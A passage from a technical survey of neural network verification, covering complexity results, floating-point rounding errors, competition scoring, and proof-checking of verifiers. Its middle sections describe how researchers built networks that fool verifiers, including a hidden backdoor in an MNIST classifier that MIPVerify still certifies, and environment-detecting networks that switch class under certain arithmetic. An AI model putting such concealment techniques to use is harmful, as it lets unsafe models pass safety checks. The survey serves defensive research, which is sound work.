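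Froese and colleagues rule out a much faster algorithm, with a running time such as 2^d · n³, even for one hidden layer, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This hypothesis, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, states that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. Under it, the exponent of n has to grow in proportion to the number of inputs and, for a fixed number of inputs, in proportion to the number of layers. The dependence on the number of layers is consistent with the hardness of the one-input networks, which are very deep.

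The number of unstable neurons gives another bound. Sälzer and Lange point out that the problem takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded. Only the unstable ones count here. With k of them, at most 2^k linear programs per rival class settle the requirement:

| Unstable neurons | Linear programs, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 1 million |
| 121 | about 3 × 10^36 |

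The last row is the average for an MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues nevertheless verified in a few seconds per image. A small k guarantees that verification is feasible, but verification can also be feasible when k is large.

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every exact verification algorithm takes time exponential in k on some networks. This is because the formula classifiers have at most one unstable neuron per variable and one per clause, and 3-SAT is already hard when the number of clauses is proportional to the number of variables. But these classifiers were not trained on data, and the networks that are hard to verify need not resemble the ones people use.

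### Adding noise to the weights

The formula networks have carefully chosen weights, so they might be rare exceptions that any small change to the weights would make easy to verify. Hard cases for the simplex algorithm are like this. It takes exponential time on some artificial problems, but its expected time becomes polynomial once a little random noise is added to the numbers in those problems.

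Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, adds independent Gaussian noise to every weight and bias of a ReLU network, clips the results to [−2, 2] and rounds them to a fixed grid. He shows that no sound and complete verifier can then have an expected running time polynomial in the network's size, its number of digits and the inverse of the noise level for every starting network. The proof assumes that randomised polynomial-time algorithms cannot solve all problems in NP, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP.

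In this result, an adversary still chooses the starting network, and only the noise is random. The result shows that hard cases do not depend on exact coincidences between weights, but it does not establish how often they arise in training.

### Sigmoids and exponentials

Exact verification of ReLU networks may be slow, but an algorithm for it exists. For networks with smooth activation functions, it is unclear whether any algorithm always terminates with the correct answer.

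If the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), replaces both ReLUs in the small network, class B's score becomes σ(x1 + x2) + σ(x1 − x2). Its maximum over the square is 2σ(1), or about 1.462, at (1, 0). With A = 1.5, the smallest margin is about 0.038, so three decimal places are enough to prove the requirement. As with input splitting on ReLU networks, the difficult case is a smallest margin of exactly 0, which no number of computed digits can confirm. For a ReLU network with rational weights, the smallest margin is rational, and linear programming finds it exactly. Sigmoids produce numbers such as 2e/(1 + e), and no general procedure is known for deciding whether combinations of such numbers are exactly 0.

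In the 1950s, Tarski asked whether an algorithm can decide every statement about real numbers that uses addition, multiplication, comparison and the exponential function. The question remains open. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) consider networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and a less common function, NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). They prove that an algorithm for verifying all such networks exists exactly when the answer to Tarski's question is yes.

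One direction is a translation. For example, y = σ(x) becomes y·(exp(x) + 1) = exp(x), a statement of the kind Tarski asked about. For the other direction, they build the logarithm out of activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln(x).

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a verification query can then express the arithmetic in Tarski's problem.

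This second direction depends on NLReLU and on queries with general linear constraints, so it does not show that checking an ordinary sigmoid classifier on a box is as hard as Tarski's problem. Isac and colleagues hope to remove NLReLU from the proof. They also cite an earlier result that verification is decidable for networks with a single hidden layer of sigmoids.

Allowing a small error removes the difficulty with exact zeros, because either answer is then acceptable when the margin is close enough to 0. Isac and colleagues cite Ruan and colleagues for the claim that this version of the problem is NP-complete, but Sälzer and Lange found a flaw in Ruan and colleagues' proof of hardness. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves hardness with an error tolerance for all common smooth activations, in networks only six neurons wide.

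Verification is decidable for a network that computes with a fixed number of bits, because the network has finitely many possible inputs. If the query only compares logits over a box, a counterexample is again a valid certificate, as Katz and colleagues originally argued, because its length is now limited. More expressive specifications can make verification harder. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer proved that verification in fixed-width arithmetic is PSPACE-complete when the specification can include conditions on bit vectors. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and it contains NP and coNP.

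## Rounding errors and the network that actually runs

The program that runs on a chip rounds its results, and the verifier usually rounds too, often in a different way. This leaves three computations to keep apart:

- The *real-valued network* is the mathematical function defined by the weights. Its results are exact.
- The *verifier's computation* produces bounds or counterexamples for that function, usually in floating-point arithmetic.
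- The *deployed network* is the program that classifies inputs in use, with a particular precision and order of operations.

Rounding errors in the verifier can make its verdict wrong for the real-valued network. Even a correct verdict for that network may not hold for the deployed one.

### Why the order of additions matters

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision. It can represent every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but just above that only the even ones. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 falls halfway between two representable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it down to 16,777,216. The order of operations therefore changes the result:

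- (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0
- (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1.

A processor and a graphics card may add the same terms in different orders. Network files in formats such as ONNX leave out these details, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) point out in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

Rounding is harmless in the small network. Each 32-bit addition has a relative rounding error of at most 2^−24, and two rounded additions lie between the inputs and B. The computed B can therefore exceed 2 by at most about 0.00000024, far too little to reach A = 2.5.

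Rounding can change the classification after a small change to the network. The change adds two hidden neurons, h3 and h4, that each output 67,108,864 (2^26) for every input, and sets A = h3 − h4 + 2.5. In real arithmetic, A is still 2.5 and the smallest margin is still 0.5. But 32-bit floating-point numbers just above 2^26 are 8 apart, so a program that computes (h3 + 2.5) − h4 rounds away the 2.5 and gets A = 0. B then exceeds A on three quarters of the square and equals it on the rest. A program that subtracts h4 from h3 first gets the correct 2.5.

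### Solver tolerances

Integer-programming solvers also introduce error by accepting small constraint violations. In the 0/1 encoding of a ReLU, the constraint h ≤ u·d forces the output h to 0 when the switch d is 0. Suppose u is 10,000 and the solver accepts any d within 0.00001 of a whole number. Then d = 0.00001 counts as 0, which means the neuron is off, but h can still be as large as 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1.

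The same happens when a neuron is on. If l is −10,000 and d is 0.99999, the constraint h ≤ z − l(1 − d) allows h to exceed z by 0.1. The small network with A = 2.1 has a smallest margin of 0.1. With these loose bounds, the solver could set h1 = 2.1 instead of 2 and h2 = 0.1 instead of 0 at (1, 1), and report a margin of −0.1. With the true bounds of −2 and 2, each neuron's output can be off by only 0.00002, and the reported margin cannot fall below 0.09996. Tight neuron bounds therefore reduce numerical errors as well as search time.

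### False alarms and false proofs

The solver's mistake at (1, 1) is a false alarm, a reported violation that does not exist. Running the network on that input gives B = 2, which exposes the mistake. A false proof, in which the verifier reports "holds" although a counterexample exists, is worse because there is no input to check.

Rounding errors that enlarge the set of values the solver considers tend to cause false alarms, while those that shrink this set or raise a lower bound can cause false proofs.

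| Error | Possible result |
|---|---|
| The solver accepts d = 0.00001 as 0 | False alarm |
| The verifier rounds a neuron's upper bound down or its lower bound up | False proof |
| The verifier rounds a lower bound on the margin from just below 0 to just above | False proof |
| The deployed network rounds a rival's logit up, or the required class's logit down | False proof for the deployed network |
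| The deployed network rounds away a violation that exists in real arithmetic | False alarm for the deployed network |

### False proofs in trained networks

To find out whether false proofs occur in ordinary trained networks, Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked Tjeng and colleagues' MIPVerify. They trained one small convolutional network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10, and picked 32 images per dataset that the verifier had proved robust. For each image, they took three steps:

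1. They darkened the image until the verifier could only just prove it robust. Lowering the brightness factor by another 10^−7 or less made the proof fail.
2. They used the verifier to find an input in the box around the darkened image whose margin was almost the smallest possible.
3. They changed that input in random steps of at most 2 × 10^−7 per pixel, without leaving the box, and kept each change that lowered the margin in the running program.

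They repeated the search for five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The table shows the number of images, out of 32, for which they found a misclassified input inside the supposedly safe box.

| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics card, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
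| Graphics card, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics card, Winograd algorithm | 7 | 25 |

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd's algorithm, which is faster but rounds less accurately, accounts for 32 of the successes. The results show that a verifier can produce false proofs about networks nobody has tampered with, but they do not measure how often ordinary proofs are false, because Jia and Rinard moved each image to the edge of what the verifier could prove.

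Loose bounds gave some protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the darkened ones, because their margins were too small for its loose bounds. This protection disappears if the attacker can also choose the weights. Jia and Rinard built a network with a final neuron that is always off in real arithmetic, but only just, and gave the competing class a constant logit of 10^−7. CROWN merged the weights of several layers, which the running program does not do, and calculated that the neuron never turns on. In all five implementations, Jia and Rinard found inputs for which rounding turned the neuron on and changed the prediction.

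### Networks built to mislead a verifier

An attacker who controls the weights can make the discrepancy as large as they like. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network in which one neuron receives ω − ω + 1, where ω is larger than 2^53, the 64-bit counterpart of 2^24. The deployed program adds the 1 last and gets 1, the correct answer. The solver inside MIPVerify rearranges the calculation in ways that users cannot control, and can get 0. The neuron works as a switch, so this error removes a whole class from the verifier's model.

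The researchers tried 8,500 combinations of ω and another parameter with three solvers (Gurobi, GLPK and CPLEX). Every combination had a counterexample, but all three solvers reported that none existed. Because a weight above 2^53 would be easy to notice, the researchers also spread ω over 20 or 50 layers as a product of ordinary-looking weights. For ω = 2^54, these weights average about 6.5 with 20 layers and 2.1 with 50. The attack still worked every time for larger ω, and it fooled all three solvers in more than 92 percent of cases for ω = 2^54.

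They then used the switch to hide a backdoor in the MNIST classifier for which Tjeng and colleagues had computed an exact error of 4.38 percent. If the top left pixel exceeds 0.05, the altered network changes its prediction to the next digit. The input set allows each pixel to change by 0.1, so every test image has a counterexample. The correct error is therefore 100 percent, but MIPVerify again reported 4.38 percent.

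Zombori and colleagues also defended against this particular attack by randomly changing each weight by up to a billionth of its size before verification. The network's accuracy stayed at 98.11 percent, but the two copies of ω no longer cancelled. In about half the cases, this permanently disabled the backdoor. In one perturbed network where the backdoor still worked, the verifier exposed it for 98.3 percent of the test images. The approval then has to apply to the perturbed network. The researchers also expect other numerical attacks to get past the defence.

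### Correct bounds on the wrong network

MIPVerify's false proofs come from errors in its own computation. Szász and colleagues examined verifiers that control such errors and return bounds guaranteed to enclose the network's output in exact real arithmetic. The deployed network's output can still lie outside these bounds.

For example, the sum of 16,777,216, 1 and 1 is exactly 16,777,218. If the verifier adds the two ones first, no rounding occurs, and its lower and upper bounds are both 16,777,218. A program that adds from left to right in 32-bit floating point loses each 1 to rounding and outputs 16,777,216. The verifier's bounds therefore exclude the program's actual output, although they are correct for the network in real arithmetic.

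Szász and colleagues built networks that use differences in rounding to detect which environment they are running in. These networks behave normally in real arithmetic and in most environments, but output a different class in an environment with a particular order or precision of operations. All the verifiers tested were vulnerable.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not prevent this either, as Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, showed. He tested a formally verified tool that computes with exact fractions. It derives from the weights a limit on how fast the margin can change, called a Lipschitz constant, and certifies an image if the margin exceeds this constant times the allowed distance. (The input set here is a ball, not a box.)

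On three normally trained networks, Murray found counterexamples only at distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6, far below the usual test distances of 0.141 to 0.3. He then added 1,000,000 to the bias of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the effect in the output layer. The biases do not affect the Lipschitz constants, and the tool still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at distance 0.3. The network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but rounding errors grew about a millionfold, and Murray found real counterexamples for 24 certified images. With similar changes to the other two networks, he refuted 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST (a set of clothing images) and 370 on CIFAR-10.

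The search can miss counterexamples, so these counts are lower bounds. Every counterexample was an ordinary image with 256 levels per colour channel, so restricting the inputs to such images would not have excluded any of them.

### Remedies and their costs

A verifier controls its own rounding errors by outward rounding: it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the exact value stays between them. For (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 it gets the range [0, 2], which contains the true value 1. Szász and colleagues' attack shows that outward rounding is not enough for the deployed network unless the bounds also cover the operations that the program performs. Zombori and colleagues note that a parallel program can group the terms of a sum in exponentially many ways, and the bounds would have to cover every grouping that can occur.

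Outward rounding also widens the bounds at every step. Murray compared his own method with ERAN, a verifier that accounts for rounding. In 32-bit arithmetic, ERAN's graphics-card version, GPUPoly, could certify almost nothing on four of five image networks.

Exact rational arithmetic removes rounding from the verifier, but it was too slow for Reluplex, and Jia and Rinard doubt that exact integer programming would be fast enough for neural networks. The neuron bounds used in the integer program would also have to be exact. Even then, the result would apply only to a deployed network that computes exactly, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that supports exact arithmetic.

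A simpler option is to require a margin above some positive threshold instead of above 0. The threshold has to exceed the largest possible rounding error, for which there is a standard formula. *TAO*, a paper on checking floating-point computations, gives it for a sum of n terms:

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u) × (|x_1| + ... + |x_n|),

where u is 2^−24 for 32-bit numbers and (n − 1)u must be below 1. *TAO* (2025) derives this for terms added one after another, and since the right side does not depend on their order, it covers every such order. For 1,000 terms between −1 and 1, the error is at most about 0.06.

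In the altered small network, A is the sum of 67,108,864, −67,108,864 and 2.5, and the formula allows an error of about 16. The smallest margin, 0.5, is far below that, so a verifier that used this threshold would not report "holds". With a fixed threshold of 0.000001, which is large enough for the original network, it would have reported "holds" for the altered one. Jia and Rinard warn against ad hoc thresholds for the same reason, and against verifying a slightly larger box than needed.

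In a deep network, errors from one layer also pass through all later layers. Murray's method bounds the total difference between the real-valued and the deployed network over the whole input set, and requires the margin to exceed the usual limit by at least that much. It covers standard 32-bit arithmetic with ReLUs and takes milliseconds per image. It rejected every certificate that he had refuted. Requirements with small positive margins become undecided, but this lost few certificates on any of his networks except the one for CIFAR-10, where measurements from a more precise run recovered most of those lost. However, the method is as loose as the Lipschitz bounds it uses, so it does not make a complete verifier sound for the deployed network.

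Quantisation avoids the problem by changing the network. If all weights and activations are multiples of fixed step sizes, the exact results are also multiples of a known step. Jia and Rinard point out that when the rounding error is less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple removes the error. For example, if the small network's inputs are multiples of 1/128, multiplying everything by 128 turns the inputs into whole numbers from −128 to 128 and A into 320. B is then a whole number no greater than 256, so the margin is at least 64 in any order of addition. An exact encoding then covers the deployed program too, as with binarised networks.

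Quantising a network makes it coarser, which may reduce its accuracy. It also changes the network's function, so the quantised version of a verified network needs its own proof. The solver has to search over whole numbers, and no value the program computes can exceed the largest number its format can hold.

One can also verify the program's source code instead of a mathematical model, using existing tools that can follow every rounding step. These tools would have to find some surprising errors. For example, the activation function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases in real arithmetic, but Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286.

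Eight verification tools were tested on 912 small C programs with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 percent of the programs and a wrong one on 3 percent. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

A verifier that covers different orders of operations may become available. In slides from February 2026, the car-parts manufacturer Continental (2026) announced two tools, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic, which it says are the only ones able to bound the errors behind such backdoors. The work was then awaiting publication.

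### Which counterexamples count at VNN-COMP

Rounding also affects how the yearly competition decides which tool is right. When two tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it. In 2025 they found that the same input could give different outputs on different hardware, so a violation on one machine might not occur on another. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* therefore reports the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that miss the specification by up to 10^−6.

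| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, tolerance 10^−6 | Credited "holds" verdicts, no tolerance | Credited "holds" verdicts, tolerance 10^−6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 1,122 | 740 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 926 | 908 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 747 | 728 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1,382 | 1,370 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1,074 | 1,072 |

The tools gave the same answers under both rules. With the tolerance, more counterexamples passed the check, and each one turned every "holds" verdict on the same problem into an error. SobolBox lost 382 credited "holds" verdicts and gained 382 errors, and losses and gains are also equal in the other rows. The number of credited "violated" verdicts did not change for any tool. The change of rule also moved nnenum ahead of NNV into fifth place.

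The additional errors need not be real mistakes, because a tolerance can make an input count as a counterexample even when the property holds. Suppose A is 2.0000005 in the small network. The smallest margin is then 0.0000005, which is positive, so "holds" is correct. But with a tolerance of 10^−6, the input (1, 0) counts as a counterexample, and a tool with a valid proof loses 150 points.

For 2026 the organisers changed the rule. Ladner and colleagues explain that the input must now satisfy the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network in a fixed software environment and check the output:

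- If the output violates the requirement exactly, the counterexample is correct. It earns full points and makes any "holds" verdict on that problem incorrect.
- If the output is within 10^−4 of violating the requirement, the counterexample also earns full points, but cannot be used against another tool's "holds" verdict.

With A = 2.0000005, a tool that reports "holds" and a tool that returns (1, 0) would both earn 10 points, although their answers contradict each other. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It prevents a tolerance from overturning a valid proof, and it avoids penalising tools for finding a genuine counterexample that the reference program rounds away. But the reference program also uses floating-point arithmetic, so it can still misjudge an input very close to the boundary. Fixing the software version makes the decision reproducible, but the decision still depends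 on the implementation.

Under the new rule, five of the 13 tools had no incorrect results in the main track. CORA and α,β-CROWN had 1 each, SobolBox 2, ACT 10, SuperSimple 14, nnenum 58, NeuralSAT 94 and Agate 955. These counts also include missing counterexamples and may reflect software bugs, so they do not measure rounding errors alone. Agate received no credit for any "violated" verdict, which suggests that many of its errors came from missing or invalid counterexamples rather than false proofs.

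## Checking the verifier: tests with known answers and proofs

When a verifier reports that a requirement is violated, it returns an input that anyone can test, but it normally returns no evidence when it reports that the requirement holds (UNSAT). If two verifiers disagree, the debugging tool *DelBugV* (2023) tests the reported counterexample. If the counterexample violates the requirement, the verifier that reported UNSAT is faulty; otherwise, the other one is. The tool then shrinks the network to make the bug easier to locate.

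This works only if some verifier reports SAT. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark of vision transformers, which are image networks built from attention layers, where no participant in the 2023 competition found a counterexample to any problem. Marabou reported that every requirement held, but these verdicts later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver it used.

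### Hidden counterexamples

A test avoids this difficulty if its designers know the answer in advance. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to have planted counterexamples in the input set, and kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks missed. Any "holds" verdict on such a problem is wrong, whatever other tools report.

The data are random. Each original input is a list of 10, 25 or 75 numbers between −1 and 1, with one of two labels, and the input set is a box that extends 0.2 or 0.5 from it in every coordinate. For half of the inputs, the researchers picked a random point near a corner of the box and trained the network to mislabel it. Training minimised the sum of two losses:

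- The first loss is positive until the wrong class leads by 0.01 at the planted point. A larger lead would make the point easier to find.
- The second loss comes from adversarial training. An attack searches each box, and the network learns to label the inputs it returns correctly.

These aims conflict, and correcting the network's answer to the latest attack often spoiled its answers to earlier ones. The researchers therefore trained on the 300 most recent attack results for each box. When they used only the latest result, they produced no hidden counterexamples in any of the four settings they tried. Without the limit on the wrong class's lead, they averaged at most 1.2 hidden counterexamples per ten attempts, compared with 5.8 to 10 with the limit.

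They then attacked each box with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps, and with a standard collection of other attacks. They discarded every planted point in a box where an attack succeeded, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from a correctly labelled input, which helps explain why attacks miss them.

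Each verifier had 100 seconds per problem:

| Verifier | Wrong "holds" verdicts | Problems with supported networks | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | 206 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | 206 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | 206 | Tanh (10), transformers (19) |
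| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | 186 | None |
| PyRAT | 0 | 186 | None |

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed on the same two networks because both compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA. Average pooling replaces each window of neighbouring values with their mean, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. Where it moved by a different amount, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Its developers have fixed the bug. Agreement between two tools is weak evidence if they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors is unknown, although its developers suspect the interaction with Gurobi.

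PyRAT's clean result is also weak evidence, because it reached no verdict on any of the 186 problems.

Zhou and colleagues planted bugs in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to test how large an error had to be before the benchmark detected it. One bug shrank the input box and the neuron bounds by a fixed fraction. It caused no wrong verdict until that fraction reached 26 to 50 percent, depending on the tool and the network. Another bug discarded random cases during branch and bound, and the benchmark did not detect it until it discarded 38 to 45 percent of them.

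The planted counterexamples were within 2 percent of the edge of the box, so even a small shrinkage would remove them. But the buggy verifiers probably still could not complete a proof. For example, suppose that in the small network A = 1.9 and a bug shrinks the square to [−r, r] in both coordinates. The largest value of B is then 2r, so no counterexample remains once r is below 0.95. However, a verifier that uses only the triangle relaxation bounds B by 3r and reports "holds" only if r is below about 0.63. If the bug shrinks the box by 20 percent, this verifier returns "unknown" and passes the test.

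### Answers known from logic or by construction

The sat-relu benchmark, used again at the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, encodes satisfiable and unsatisfiable Boolean formulas as networks. A SAT solver can settle each formula, which gives the correct answer without analysing the network. The unsatisfiable formulas also test whether a verifier can complete a correct proof. With the 3-SAT construction given earlier, the smallest margin is either −0.5 or at least 0.5, so small rounding errors cannot change the answer.

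Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, generate networks whose robustness follows from a short argument. One design passes each input x through

t + ReLU(a − x) + ReLU(x − b),

which equals t for every x between a and b. If the input's whole range lies in that interval, the rest of the network receives a constant, however large it is. A single run then settles the requirement for the entire box.

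Another design adds up differences of the form ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c), with b > c. These differences are never negative, but bounding the two ReLUs separately can give a negative lower bound. For example, if s is in [−1, 1], b = 0.5 and c = 0, the two outputs range over [0, 1.5] and [0, 1], so the lower bound on their difference is −1.

The researchers also used integer programming to compute the exact distance to the nearest misclassified input, then set the box slightly smaller than that distance. For the small network with A = 2.5, the distance from the origin is 1.25, and a box 0.999 times that size has a smallest margin of 0.0025. These labels are less independent than the others because they rely on the solver that computed the distance.

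The requirement holds in all 225 test problems, but several of the five verifiers reported violations, mostly because of numerical tolerances. α,β-CROWN proved it in 193 problems, NeuralSAT in 188, PyRAT in 160, Marabou in 122 and nnenum in 105. The counts differ partly because some tools do not support every network type.

In a separate test, Troxell and colleagues made the box slightly larger than the exact distance, so a counterexample existed. One popular verifier wrongly reported "holds" because it mishandled an OR in the output conditions. The bug, since fixed, could affect any classifier with more than two classes.

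Tests with known answers are just as useful for tools that analyse a network's source code. When Manino and colleagues tested such tools on C programs, CBMC gave 492 definite verdicts, more than any other tool, and nearly a quarter of them were wrong.

### Comparing bounds with actual runs

Testers may be able to detect a faulty bound well before it leads to a wrong verdict. ACT, an entrant in the 2026 competition, runs the network on sampled inputs and checks whether the results lie within the bounds it has computed. Suppose a verifier has computed an upper bound of 0.5 for z1 in the small network. Running the network on (1, 0.5) gives z1 = 1.5, which exposes the error and shows which neuron it affects. This check works even if the requirement holds, so the tester does not need a counterexample.

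Sampling can miss small errors. If the bound on z1 were 1.99 instead of 2, only inputs with x1 + x2 > 1.99 would expose the error, and a random point in the square has a 1 in 80,000 chance of being such an input. This check also doesn't detect a verifier that skips a case, since all the bounds it did compute may be correct.

Other tools check the mathematical rules that produce the bounds. *ConstraintFlow* (2024) presents a language for writing such rules and a procedure that searches for a case where a rule gives a wrong bound. Its developers planted random errors in existing rules, for example by replacing a lower bound with an upper one, and the procedure detected unsound rules for every type of operation. For basic operations, this usually took less than a second.

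Swapping l and u in the slanted side of the triangle is an error of this kind. For the range [−2, 2], the swap changes the correct limit h ≤ z/2 + 1 to h ≤ z/2 − 1. At z = 2 this limits h to 0, although the ReLU outputs 2.

*Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) describes a related procedure, ProveSound, which checks a rule for all networks up to a fixed size at once. Both procedures check the rule as written in the special language, so a separately written program can still implement it incorrectly or introduce rounding errors.

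### A proof for one case

A mature verifier is a large program that runs on several platforms. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying one directly as nearly infeasible. Instead, the verifier can produce a proof for each "holds" verdict, and a much simpler program, the proof checker, can check it.

The proof follows the tree of cases that the verifier has split the problem into. At each leaf of the tree, the verifier has found that the linear constraints have no solution. It can prove this by giving each constraint a multiplier, chosen so that the weighted constraints add up to a contradiction. In the small network with A = 2.5, the leaf where both neurons are on has these constraints:

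| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| h1 + h2 − 2.5 ≥ 0 (B reaches A) | 1 |
| x1 + x2 − h1 = 0 (neuron 1 is on) | 1 |
| x1 − x2 − h2 = 0 (neuron 2 is on) | 1 |
| 1 − x1 ≥ 0 (the input is in the square) | 2 |

The first three lines add up to 2·x1 − 2.5 ≥ 0. Adding twice the last line cancels x1 and leaves −0.5 ≥ 0, which is false, so no input can satisfy all four constraints.

The multipliers of inequalities must not be negative, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality. By Farkas's lemma, suitable multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints like this one has no solution. They have to be found with a linear solver but can be checked using only multiplication and addition.

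The multipliers need not be exact, provided that the checker uses exact arithmetic and every variable has bounds. Suppose the solver outputs 1.001 instead of 1 for neuron 1. The sum is then −0.5 + 0.001·(x1 + x2 − h1). Since x1 and x2 are at most 1 and h1 is at least 0, the sum is at most −0.498, still negative. An error in a multiplier can invalidate the proof if the sum with exact multipliers is only slightly below zero.

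### A proof for the whole tree

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, added such proofs to Marabou. The checker reads the query and the proof, then confirms that

- the constraints at the top of the tree match the query
- every split divides a ReLU of the network into its on and off cases, and neither is missing
- the multipliers at every leaf give a contradiction.

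The second check ensures that the leaves cover the whole input set.

The tree for the small network has two more leaves. In one, neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, which again leads to the contradiction 0 ≥ 0.5. In the other, neuron 1 is off and neuron 2 is undecided, and the query requires h2 ≥ 2.5. To contradict this, the proof needs the bound h2 ≤ 2, which follows from z2 ≤ 2 because a ReLU's output cannot exceed a positive upper bound on its input.

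This last step depends on the shape of the ReLU, so no combination of linear constraints can justify it. The proof records it as a lemma, together with the rule used and a proof of z2 ≤ 2. The checker accepts only rules from a fixed list.

Isac and colleagues' method handles output conditions joined by AND, so a classifier with K classes needs K − 1 proofs, one for each rival class, and someone has to check that none is missing. The proof for class C in the small network needs no split, because the bounds h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≥ 0 keep C below 2.5.

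A solver may tighten bounds thousands of times in one run, and many of these steps contribute nothing to the final contradiction. Isac and colleagues keep one list of multipliers for each variable's current lower bound and one for its upper bound, instead of storing a proof for every step. This limits the storage at each leaf, but Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the proof still grows with the number of splits.

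### Overhead, checking time and failed proofs

Isac and colleagues tested four properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Marabou reported UNSAT for 113 of the 180 queries, and the proofs contained over 1.46 million leaves, an average of about 13,000 per proof. Writing the proofs added an average of 5.7 percent to the running time. The researchers switched off the bound-tightening methods in Marabou that could not yet produce proofs, so the 5.7 percent does not include any time lost by switching them off.

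Checking a proof was usually much faster than solving the query. The paper gives the average saving as "a factor of 66.5%", which probably means checking took about a third of the solving time.

The checker rejected 77 leaves, spread over 16 queries. Isac and colleagues passed these leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed in under 20 seconds per leaf that none had a solution. Marabou's verdicts were therefore right, although some of its multipliers were wrong. General SMT solvers perform badly on whole networks, but they can check a few leaves once another tool has divided the problem.

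According to *Marabou 2.0*, proof production in 2024 still worked with only some of the tool's features. Other verifiers could in principle produce similar proofs. For example, the slopes and split multipliers in β-CROWN are also weights that combine constraints, but a complete proof would have to justify the bounds on hidden neurons too.

### Can the checker be trusted?

A checker can contain bugs too. Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* notes, so rounding can also affect it.

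Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, wrote a replacement checker in Imandra, an industrial theorem prover that can calculate with unlimited precision. Imandra can both run the checker and prove theorems about it. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) reports a proof that if the checker's core accepts a certificate, the query has no solution. However, Marabou writes its multipliers in a different form, and the proof that they can be converted correctly is a pen-and-paper one.

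*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes a solver-independent certificate format. The solver exports its multipliers as fractions, and the checker uses exact arithmetic to confirm contradictions, tightened bounds and learned cuts. The solver can then use fast, inexact arithmetic without risking soundness.

Proofs can also contain unnecessary lemmas. In the small network, a solver may record both h1 ≤ 2 and h2 ≤ 2, although none of the three leaves for class B uses h1 ≤ 2. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) aims to make such proofs smaller.

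Some verifiers simplify a large network into a smaller, abstract one before searching, and existing proof-producing tools could not cover this step. Elboher and colleagues divide the proof into one part showing that the requirement holds for the abstract network and another showing that this result carries over to the original.

### Errors outside the proof

A proof covers only the steps taken after the verifier starts recording it. In Isac and colleagues' experiments, Marabou simplified each query before it began recording. If this preprocessing had removed a counterexample, the checker could still have accepted the proof, because the proof would have been valid for the simplified query.

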